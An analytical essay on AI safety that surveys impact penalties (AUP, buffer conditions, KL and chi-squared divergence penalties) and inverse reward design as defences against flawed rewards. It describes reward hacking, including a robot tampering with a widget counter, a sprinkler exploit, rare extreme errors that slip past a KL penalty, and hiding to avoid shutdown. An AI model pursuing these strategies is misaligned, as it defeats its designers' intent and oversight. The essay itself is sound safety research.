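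Donald Hobson made the same point in a comment on the post. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which would probably involve taking over the universe, and said he would prefer a hard constraint. TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that there are good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints.

The reply works only if the designers bound the reward in the right way. If they divide every reward by 1,000, all the scores fit between 0 and 1, but careful production is worth 0.006 and still never appears. If they cap the reward at 10 before rescaling, stripping the town loses its advantage and the original order returns. This is the cap that Armstrong and Levinstein recommended. The designers could also combine the two rules by applying the trade-off only to plans below a hard ceiling. A ceiling of 50 would exclude stripping the town even if it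 earned 1,000 points, but the designers would need to know roughly where to put the ceiling.

### The buffer

The designers need a gap between the allowance at which the robot starts useful work and the allowance at which it might choose a disaster. TurnTrout calls the sequence of plans α-buffered if the second allowance is at least 1 + α times the first. If the sequence is 1-buffered, for example, the robot won't choose a disaster until the allowance k is at least twice what an acceptable plan needs.

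For rewards between 0 and 1, the following is enough to guarantee an α-buffer under the trade-off rule:

(smallest impact of a disaster / largest impact of an acceptable plan) × (best acceptable reward − worst acceptable reward) ≥ 1 + α

Dominated plans don't count here, since the agent never chooses them. The condition combines two bounds. A disaster can earn at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until k is at least its impact. The best acceptable plan beats every plan that scores below the acceptable range once k reaches the largest acceptable impact divided by the spread of acceptable rewards.

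In TurnTrout's example, every disaster has at least ten times the impact of the acceptable plans, and the acceptable rewards have a spread of 0.3. Multiplying these gives 3, which guarantees a 2-buffer. A finer version of the condition compares disasters with the acceptable plan the agent will already have, instead of with doing nothing. If the worst acceptable plan scores 0.4, a disaster adds at least 9 units of impact and at most 0.6 of reward, and the product rises to 4.5. The post calls this a 4.5-buffer, but by its definition it is a 3.5-buffer.

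According to the post, one advantage is that designers need not know how overvalued a disaster might be. That is true once they know how much of the range from 0 to 1 the acceptable plans occupy, but overvaluation also affects that share. In the factory with the 1,000-point disaster, stripping the town has 50 times the impact of careful production, and after rescaling, only 0.006 separates careful production from doing nothing. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, so the condition does not guarantee a buffer, and there is none.

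### Starting low and knowing when to stop

TurnTrout imagines a team about to launch a capable AI. The team has proved that the plans are 1-buffered, and it intends to start at k = 1 and raise k modestly until it gets good results. But nobody has shown that k = 1 is safe. A buffer is a ratio, so it does not determine where the sequence begins. If the factory's software recorded impact in thousands of units, stripping the town would become attractive at k = 0.045, and a robot started at k = 1 would do it on the first run.

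TurnTrout suggests starting k at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time. Larger steps may also be safe if the buffer is wide. With a 2-buffer, the owners can double k each time without skipping the acceptable range, but multiplying it by ten might skip it.

Alternatively, the designers can estimate the quantities in the buffer condition and set k directly. If acceptable plans have an impact of at most 1 and a reward spread of 0.3, the robot will have moved past unacceptably poor plans by k = 3.3. If disasters have an impact of at least 10, none appears before k = 10. According to the post, four such numbers are enough to get a reasonable plan on the first try, though people would still have to estimate them informally. Any error in the estimated impact of the smallest disaster would also make the estimated margin of safety wrong.

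Raising k indefinitely removes the protection under either rule. TurnTrout proves that every such agent eventually picks the plan with the highest reward, just as an agent with no penalty would. In the factory this happens above k = 45, or from k = 100 under the budget rule. Safety therefore depends on the owners stopping in time, but they have a reason to continue, because raising k from 3 to above 4 can increase their reward from 6 to 8. If the belt takes a week to wear out, the first results will look like an improvement.

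### Where to draw the line for a disaster

The buffer condition uses the smallest impact of any disaster, so someone has to decide which plans are disasters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes a scale based on the true reward. Baseline value is what people could expect if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is what they could expect from a world whose history had nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, that history follows the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the true reward. An agent's performance is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

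expected value with the agent ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

The paper illustrates this with a player of the computer game Minecraft who spends a long time building a city. A history unrelated to the player's wishes might leave only randomly scattered blocks or empty air, and either would destroy everything the player had built. If the player is afraid of spiders, the worst possible city might consist entirely of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The paper doesn't use the worst case as its reference because the usual worry is that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to what people want, not malicious.

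Suppose the factory's town has a baseline value of 100 and an orthogonal value of 0. If fast production leaves the town with 97, that plan's η is 0.03. If stripping the town leaves it with 10, that plan's η is 0.9. Owners who set the threshold for disaster at 0.5 count only stripping the town as a disaster, and k can grow 135-fold before the robot chooses it. Owners who set the threshold at 0.02 also count fast production, so k can grow only 12-fold before the robot chooses a disastrous plan. The width of a buffer therefore means little unless we know what the designers want to avoid.

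The scale also shows that an agent can do harm without having any measured impact. In the paper's numerical example, people keep moving a simple grid world closer to what they want. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from expected improvements. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze this world would leave people with 4.1, a loss of about 47%, but a penalty that compares the world with its starting state would register no change.

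Because the definition uses expected values, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1%. Designers who used it to label plans would probably want a separate limit on the probability of ruin. They also couldn't build the scale into the agent, because they would need the true reward to calculate it.

### Whether disasters register as large changes

The example above assumed that disasters have ten times the impact of acceptable plans, but existing measures don't always produce that ratio. In the earlier AUP example, an action that reduced all three auxiliary goals to zero would change them only as much as 60 careful steps would, so, ignoring discounting, the ten-to-one ratio holds only for jobs of up to six careful steps. Relative reachability also limits the ratio. If an acceptable plan breaks one vase, no disaster can have more than twice its impact.

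AUP does better when a disaster involves a gain in power. The penalty for the robot that hid to avoid shutdown was as large as that for 420 careful steps. AUP would therefore give a wide buffer between acceptable and disastrous plans if disasters generally involved gains in power.

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* proposes that acceptable plans generally do come before disastrous ones. The idea is that the best policies for misaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because power is useful for achieving those goals. An agent rewarded for making widgets gains nothing from harming a town, but it may take the town's electricity to make more of them. The conjecture allows that some misaligned goals don't lead to catastrophe, and that others do for reasons other than power. A chemical plant that releases a small quantity of toxic waste, for example, gains no power by doing so.

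These exceptions matter for the buffer because the theorem requires a lower limit on the impact of every disaster the agent could choose, while the conjecture describes only a tendency. A single low-impact disaster with a high enough reward would remove the guarantee.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. In a comment on TurnTrout's 2018 proposal, he argued that it is hard to design an impact measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophic plan, and still lets the agent do some useful things, all at once.

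Shah pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing would meet nearly all of the proposal's stated requirements. Utility in the proposal runs from 0 to 1, so no penalized action could be worth taking. The agent would be safe without anyone having consulted human values, but it would never do anything.

He also described a less artificial case. Suppose people are used to the action that defines the unit of impact, such as making a paperclip, but any unfamiliar action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Being switched off would reduce the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal. If making a paperclip changes those abilities by one part in ten thousand, and an unfamiliar action raises the chance of shutdown by one in a hundred, the penalty for the unfamiliar action is roughly a hundred times as large. An agent limited to the impact of making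 a few paperclips could therefore take no unfamiliar actions.

The owners could raise k, but that doesn't help with the fixed penalty, which assigns the same impact to every plan other than doing nothing. The first plan to become worthwhile is then the one with the highest reward, which in the factory is stripping the town. A useful measure must therefore also distinguish between active plans, which is what the buffer condition tests. The fixed penalty fails this test because its ratio of impacts is 1.

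AUP's defenders reply that an AI that does only small things shouldn't need a full specification of what people value, even if one that does large good things would. In a later review, TurnTrout argues more specifically that, unless someone has given the agent an "evil" goal, it has a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its own ends. A penalty on becoming more able would remove that reason, and the designers could impose it without knowing anything in particular about human values.

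This is a serious answer for disasters that come from seeking power, but a weaker one for the toxic waste. Another comment on the 2018 proposal explains why such exchanges tend not to settle the matter. A critic finds a case where the measure behaves strangely, and the defender answers that some other feature of the design handles it. The critic still has no reason to think that the features together capture the underlying idea, so they expect more such cases. To change the critic's mind, the defender would need an argument that covers all possible cases. The buffer theorem provides one for anyone who already knows the ratio of impacts, but nobody has shown that a measure free of human values produces a large enough ratio in general.

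Shah's three demands are hardest to reconcile when designers insist on meeting all of them fully. Owners can let their values influence the measure a little, for instance by choosing auxiliary goals that involve an intact belt and uninjured workers. The measure is then less independent of human values, but safe and useful behaviour is more likely. For a factory robot, that trade-off seems reasonable.

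### Ranking low impact above the task

The designers could also avoid trading impact against reward at all. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an agent separately on five things, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The impact score is a version of AUP for an agent that is unsure of the state of the world. It measures the average change in the expected value of the auxiliary goals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

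The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, but the weights differ so much that a gain in the task can't make up for avoidable impact. If the task reward lies between −B and B, the requirement is

weight on low impact / weight on the task > 2B / smallest non-zero penalty

The task reward can never improve by more than 2B, so even the smallest avoidable impact costs more than the task could repay.

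This amounts to the trade-off rule with k so small that the robot never chooses a plan with any impact. In the factory's units, with rewards between −10 and 10 and a smallest non-zero impact of 2, k must be below 0.1. The robot does nothing, because it would choose careful production only if k were above 1/3. If the flawed reward can reach 1,000, k must be below 0.001. This rules out both the overvalued disaster and careful production.

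Nayebi's agent avoids this idleness by proposing actions to a human. In the main proof's one-round game, the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to approve or refuse it. The weights make it always choose the third option. The task reward then affects only which truthful message the agent sends with its proposal.

The proof assumes that some message reduces the impact penalty to zero. This is plausible if the auxiliary goals concern things like a working off-switch, but less so if they depend on the work itself, since approved widget production would then change them too. In that case, the truthful message that changed them least would come first in the strict ranking, even if it made approval less likely.

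The ranking alone doesn't make the agent beneficial. Nayebi gives an example in which the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, and then does harm. If the human instead refuses whenever switching off has the higher expected value, and switching off does no harm on average, the expected task reward is at least zero, which an idle robot also achieves. The proof doesn't show that people benefit when the task reward is misspecified, because it uses that reward to measure benefit.

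The guarantee is harder to extend to longer tasks, because many later rewards can outweigh a small penalty now. Nayebi finds that larger weights can prevent this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, even in the most favourable case. At γ = 1/3, a reward two steps away counts for a ninth of an immediate one, so the agent would hardly plan ahead. For larger γ, Nayebi relies on clipping rewards, or cutting them off at a fixed limit. The proof also assumes that the impact penalty takes only finitely many values. If penalties could come arbitrarily close to zero, as they might for a robot with continuous movements, no finite weight would be large enough. Nayebi leaves continuous action spaces to future work.

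The strict ranking also makes errors in the impact measure matter more. An agent that may choose only zero-impact plans will pick the best-scoring plan that the measure rates at zero, and that plan could be to build a powerful helper. Nayebi requires every agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five scores, which blocks the simplest version of this plan, but the inherited impact score would have the same errors.

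## Which errors in the reward a penalty makes up for

Even after the designers find a safe allowance, the agent uses the flawed reward to choose among the remaining plans. If it takes that reward literally, without trying to work out what the designers meant, whether its work is useful to them depends on what is wrong with the reward. A penalty can help a great deal when the reward leaves things out, but much less when the reward favours something the designers dislike.

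### A reward that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes that reward.

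The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, community well-being is extremely hard, and the other two lie in between. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

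Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system ends with about 7.1 of each of the two rewarded attributes and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Whichever two attributes the reward covers, true utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation rises for a while before it falls below its starting level, so early results would look encouraging.

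If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because the robot can always improve its score by moving resources out of an attribute that earns nothing. That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility falls below any level one cares to name under two conditions:

- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded.
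- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Suppose x units of an attribute are worth 1 − 2^(−x) points, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. Suppose also that attributes can go negative, as savings can turn into debt. At −10, the omitted attribute is worth −1,023 points to the person, while no amount of any other attribute is worth more than 1 point. The robot will still lower the omitted attribute from −10 to −11 for a tiny gain in its reward.

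A reward that leaves out some attributes can be harmless if returns don't diminish. If a unit of any attribute is always worth one point to the person, the robot can move everything into the attributes it is rewarded for, and the person is exactly as well off as before.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then change the model so that the robot must leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. They also assume that the reward matches true utility whenever the omitted attributes have those values. Under these assumptions, any gain in the reward is an equal gain in true utility.

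Suppose attributes a, b and c share 12 units, and true utility is √a + √b + √c. The reward is √a + √b, which omits c. The world starts at (1, 7, 4), where true utility is 5.65. With no penalty, the agent splits all 12 units evenly between a and b and reaches (6, 6, 0), where true utility is 4.90. If it must keep c at 4, it splits the other 8 evenly and reaches (4, 4, 4), where true utility is 6.

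This is the highest utility that 12 units can produce, but only because c happened to start at the right level. An agent that starts from (1, 10, 1) and holds c fixed reaches (5.5, 5.5, 1), which raises utility from 5.16 to 5.69. The designers still benefit, although c stays lower than they would like.

The same 12 units can be used to test other errors. The last column shows true utility when the agent holds every omitted attribute at its starting value:

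| Reward | At the start | No penalty | Omitted attributes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b | 5.65 | 4.90 | 6.00 |
| √a + 2√b | 5.65 | 4.65 | 5.79 |
| √a + 3√b | 5.65 | 4.38 | 5.58 |
| √a | 5.65 | 3.46 | 5.65 |
| √a + √b, but the designers dislike a | 3.65 | 0 | 2.00 |

In the second and third rows, the reward also gives b too much weight. Holding c fixed doesn't correct the weights, but the agent still improves on the starting state if they are only moderately wrong, which here means overweighting b by a factor of less than about 2.65. Beyond that, it moves too much from a to b and leaves the designers slightly worse off. Wrong weights were also among the milder errors in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

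If the reward covers only a, the agent must hold both b and c fixed. All 12 units are already in use, so the agent has nothing to add to a and the world stays as it was. The penalty only prevents true utility from falling to 3.46. If another 3 units were available and unused, the agent would raise a to 4 and true utility to 6.65. How much good a penalised agent can do with a very incomplete reward therefore depends on how many resources it can use without taking them from something else.

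In the last row, the designers dislike a, perhaps because it is engagement that comes from making people angry. True utility is −√a + √b + √c, which falls from 3.65 to 2 when the penalty holds c fixed and to 0 without the penalty. The penalty prevents more than half of the harm, but the agent still does harm and no good, so an idle agent would have been better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because they assume that people want more of every attribute.

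### A penalty that covers every change

Holding the omitted attributes fixed is hard, because designers who could list those attributes could also have put them in the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and note that existing impact measures try to avoid the problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole. They expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

Penalizing every change can have a different effect from penalizing changes to the omitted attributes alone. Suppose the reward is again √a + √b, and the agent loses λ points for each unit by which any attribute changes. Moving one unit into a changes two attributes, so the penalty is 2λ whether the unit comes from b or c. But taking it from b also reduces the √b term of the reward, so the agent takes from c first.

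If λ is 0.25 or more, the agent does nothing. At about 0.16, it stops at (2.5, 7, 2.5), where true utility is 5.81. At 0.125, it continues to (4, 7, 1), where utility is back to its starting value of 5.65, and any weaker penalty leaves the designers worse off than they started. The agent is therefore useful only when λ is between 0.125 and 0.25. In that range, it moves resources to a from c, which its reward ignores, and this helps because a was scarcer than c at the start. If a had been plentiful and c scarce, moving even the first unit would have done harm.

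Designers can do better if they revise the reward as the agent works. In another version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer regularly replaces the reward with one that covers only two attributes, the one where extra resources currently do the most good and the one where they do the least. The agent holds the other attributes fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. If the agent starts at (1, 7, 4), the first such reward covers a and b and takes it straight to (4, 4, 4). The designer must know how much each attribute currently matters, and the agent must not interfere with the revisions.

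### A reward that is right almost everywhere

A reward can be dangerous even if it omits no attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is that a reward can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. The paper studies errors other than omitted attributes, including rewards that match people's judgments of nearly every state of the world.

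In the simplest model, people and the agent each score a finite number of states from 0 to 1, and training ensures that the scores differ on at most a certain fraction of states. If people score every state below 1, a single wrong score is enough for catastrophe. If the agent gives the worst state a 1, that state ranks above every other, and a powerful enough agent will bring it about.

Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People score the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one train turns, and 0 if both turn, because the trains then crash. The agent gives the first three settings the same scores as people do but gives the crash a 1, so it chooses the crash.

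An impact penalty would help here. If the agent loses λ points for each switch it moves away from straight, the crash scores 1 − 2λ, which is below 0.9 once λ exceeds 0.05. The agent then leaves both trains on the straight track. But the penalty works only because the crash requires moving more switches than the best setting does. If the trains would crash unless someone moved a switch, the same penalty would favor the crash.

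The theorem shows that a catastrophic reward can pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous version of the model, such rewards exist no matter how strict the test is. They recommend limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example with a quantilizer, which picks from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best.

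### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers can also limit an agent by penalising it for behaving differently from a known policy, called the base policy. Such a penalty needs no list of attributes or auxiliary goals, but the choice of base policy matters. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes will typically be harmless but useless. For example, a coding agent that took random actions on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single edit accepted. A base policy that already does the job passably is a better choice.

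Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee for this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume the flawed reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters, where a situation is a state together with the action taken in it. This assumption is modest, since in ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that never arise under the base policy, and drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

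Let the old share of a situation be the fraction of time that the base policy spends in it, with later time discounted, and let the new share be the same fraction for the trained agent. The difference between the two policies is

D = the sum over situations of (new share − old share)² / old share

This quantity is known as the chi-squared divergence. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

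true gain ≥ (1/r) × (flawed gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

The flawed reward is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy, the error has a variance of 1 − r². An agent that differs from the base policy by D can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × D). If the flawed reward has risen by more than that, the rest of the rise must come from an increase in the true reward.

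Suppose r is 0.8 and D is 0.25, as when the agent spends 75% of its time in situations that used to take up 50%. The error can then account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of the rise in the flawed reward. If the flawed reward has risen by 0.4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the flawed reward has risen by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen.

An agent that maximises the right-hand side of the formula cannot do worse than the base policy, because copying the base policy gives a value of zero, but it may not do any better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the right-hand side never rises above zero. For every such correlation, they also construct cases where maximising the right-hand side leads to the best policy by the true reward.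 The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that the base policy never enters, so it doesn't help an agent that can improve only by doing something new.

The right penalty strength is √(1 − r²) multiplied by the standard deviation of the flawed reward, where r is the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one. A well-correlated reward therefore needs a weaker penalty. Designers don't have the true reward, so they would have to estimate r, perhaps by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour.

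### Similar actions and similar outcomes

The usual penalty of this kind compares actions instead of situations. In each state the agent encounters, it measures how far the agent's choice of action differs from the base policy's. This is easier to calculate, but small differences in action can add up to a very different outcome. If a factory robot has a 1% chance at each step of running the belt too fast and permanently breaking it, the belt lasts 100 steps on average. If the chance is 2%, the belt lasts only 50 steps on average, although the robot's choices at each step are almost the same.

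Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for nearly every penalty on differences in action, and any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case in which an agent can improve its penalised score while lowering the true reward.

They compared the two kinds of penalty in several simulated settings with flawed rewards. The traffic and epidemic settings came from Pan and colleagues' experiments. In a third setting, an agent gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with chi-squared penalties. Higher numbers are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

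| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did far worse than the base policy in every environment when it had no penalty, but a penalty on situations made it do better than the base policy in all of them, even though the reward was still wrong. In traffic and insulin, the penalised agent achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. A reward for the wrong target can therefore still be useful if the agent stays close enough to behaviour for which that target made sense.

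In the epidemic, the agent achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The reward omits political costs, which is the kind of error that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot handles well. But the base policy was far from the best one, and an agent that stays close to a poor policy can't improve on it much.

These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they are, because each figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths. Designers without the true reward couldn't pick the best strength this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on situations also worked over a wider range of strengths.

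### Rare but enormous errors

Companies that train chatbots commonly use a penalty on differences in behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they learn a reward from people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the model to score well on it. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of

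log(new probability / old probability)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a penalty for differing from the original model can fail completely. They treat the flawed reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that the original model produces an answer with a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. When it is, some policies can score arbitrarily high on the flawed reward and barely differ from the original model, yet achieve no more true utility than it does.

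Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A model that produces such errors 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that produces errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points on average, but its divergence is only about 0.0003. Making the errors larger and rarer can therefore bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without reducing this gain. In the factory, the robot would behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally touch the loose cable on the widget counter.

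This strategy doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it matters even when the errors average zero. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, only mediocre answers have any error, and the errors vary more than true quality does. The answers with the highest scores are then almost all mediocre ones whose errors happened to raise their scores, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve quality.

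To see which kind of error occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. For one, they scored 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If 1% of answers were the best text they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Later rewards may also have heavier tails, since some quantities that could serve as rewards, such as profits from trading shares, are heavy-tailed.

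The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, which allows real improvement. They expect worse results if designers fix the divergence at a target level, as some do, because the agent can then increase its score by making rare errors more extreme.

These findings are compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which uses a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty. In the example where an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence roughly 500-fold but raises the chi-squared divergence about 1,000-fold. The chi-squared penalty therefore removes the advantage of rare, enormous errors. It fails only if the tail is so heavy that the flawed reward has infinite variance, because then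 the correlation r is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, so the choice of penalty made little difference in that experiment.

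*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) extends this idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared. It proves that limiting such a divergence also limits the flawed reward, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. This prevents runaway scores but does not by itself increase the true reward.

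Other recent work changes the reward the agent maximises. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic, because ordinary reward models may overrate answers unlike those they learned from. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but worsened them with the pessimistic one, which suggests that the penalty had helped by compensating for overrated answers and did harm otherwise.

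## The reward as evidence of what its designers want

Designers usually choose a reward because it works in the cases they have in mind. The factory's owners probably watched the robot make widgets at various speeds and adjusted the reward until it behaved well. They never tested a plan to strip the town for parts, so a reward that gave that plan −1,000 points would have passed the same tests as one that gave it 1,000. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want from ordinary production, but almost no evidence of what they think about stripping the town.

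This gives some support to the third premise, that among plans that change little, those that score well on the flawed reward tend to serve the designers' intention. Many low-impact plans resemble ones the designers tested, and for those a high score is evidence that the plan does what the designers want. But some low-impact plans are unlike anything they tested. Touching the loose cable on the widget counter changes very little, and nobody tried it in the tests. The people who rewarded high average speed presumably never pictured a car waiting on the ramp forever. Designers may also have tested plans that change a lot, as when the owners of a demolition robot test it on real buildings. The premise is therefore supported only for low-impact plans that resemble the designers' tests.

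A standard AUP agent doesn't treat its reward as evidence of what its designers want, so it counts a million points from the cable in full. If the third premise holds for such an agent, it holds because of how its designers chose the reward.

### Working backwards from the reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that does reason about its designers' choice of reward. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. Rob later encounters lava and has to decide what the omission means.

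Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Rob can similarly ask what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environment they designed for:

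chance of choosing this reward, given a true reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks at random and her choice tells Rob nothing. Rob then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each true reward is, given the reward Alice chose:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × true value of this behaviour) / (sum of exp(β × true value) over every reward she could have chosen)

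Suppose Alice can choose between a reward that keeps Rob on the dirt and one that sends it across the grass, and she chooses the dirt. Rob considers four possible true rewards, which combine two attitudes to grass with two attitudes to lava. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 2 to her and the grass route 0. If she cares only about speed, the values are reversed. With β at 1, she would choose the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

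| Possible true reward | Probability before | Chance of choosing the dirt reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass, doesn't mind lava | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Dislikes grass, hates lava | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Wants speed, doesn't mind lava | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wants speed, hates lava | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Rob is now 88% sure that Alice dislikes grass. But Rob still thinks there is a 50% chance that she hates lava, because the training field had no lava and she would have made the same choice either way.

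The division in the formula stops Rob from favouring true rewards just because they give every route more points. Adding 100 points to every route would give Alice no extra reason to pick the dirt reward, and the 100 points cancel. Computing the exact sum is usually impractical, since Rob would have to plan its best behaviour for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a limited sample of alternative rewards. The other has Rob pretend that Alice demonstrated the dirt route β times and infer her goals from those demonstrations.

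### Caution about the unfamiliar

Rob may still cross lava even if it knows it is unsure whether Alice minds. Suppose a shortcut through lava is worth 10 if Alice doesn't mind lava and −4 if she hates it, while the way round is worth 2 either way. If both possibilities are equally likely, the shortcut is worth 3 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −4 for the shortcut and 2 for the way round, so Rob goes round.

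Comparing plans by their worst cases requires a common reference point for the possible rewards, however. Suppose plan A scores 5 under one possible reward and 0 under another, while plan B scores 3 and 1. Plan B has the better worst case. Adding 10 to both scores under the second reward doesn't change the preferences that reward represents, but it gives plan A the better worst case.

One remedy is to fix the score of the starting state at zero under every possible reward. Rob then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, much like a low-impact agent that uses the starting state as its baseline. Another remedy is to set the zero at the average behaviour from training, so that Rob falls back on what worked there. This training reference did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' early tests, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test fields. They also found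 that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable. A single sampled reward then needs to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain, instead of all at once.

The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps replaced 5% of the ground with lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recorded how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had chosen the reward for maps without it. A robot that took the reward literally might walk straight across the lava, while the cautious robot reliably went round it.

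A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. When the reward relied on the wrong sensor, a literal robot went to the lava. The cautious robot allowed for the possibility that the reward should have used the other sensor, which would have worked equally well in training, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

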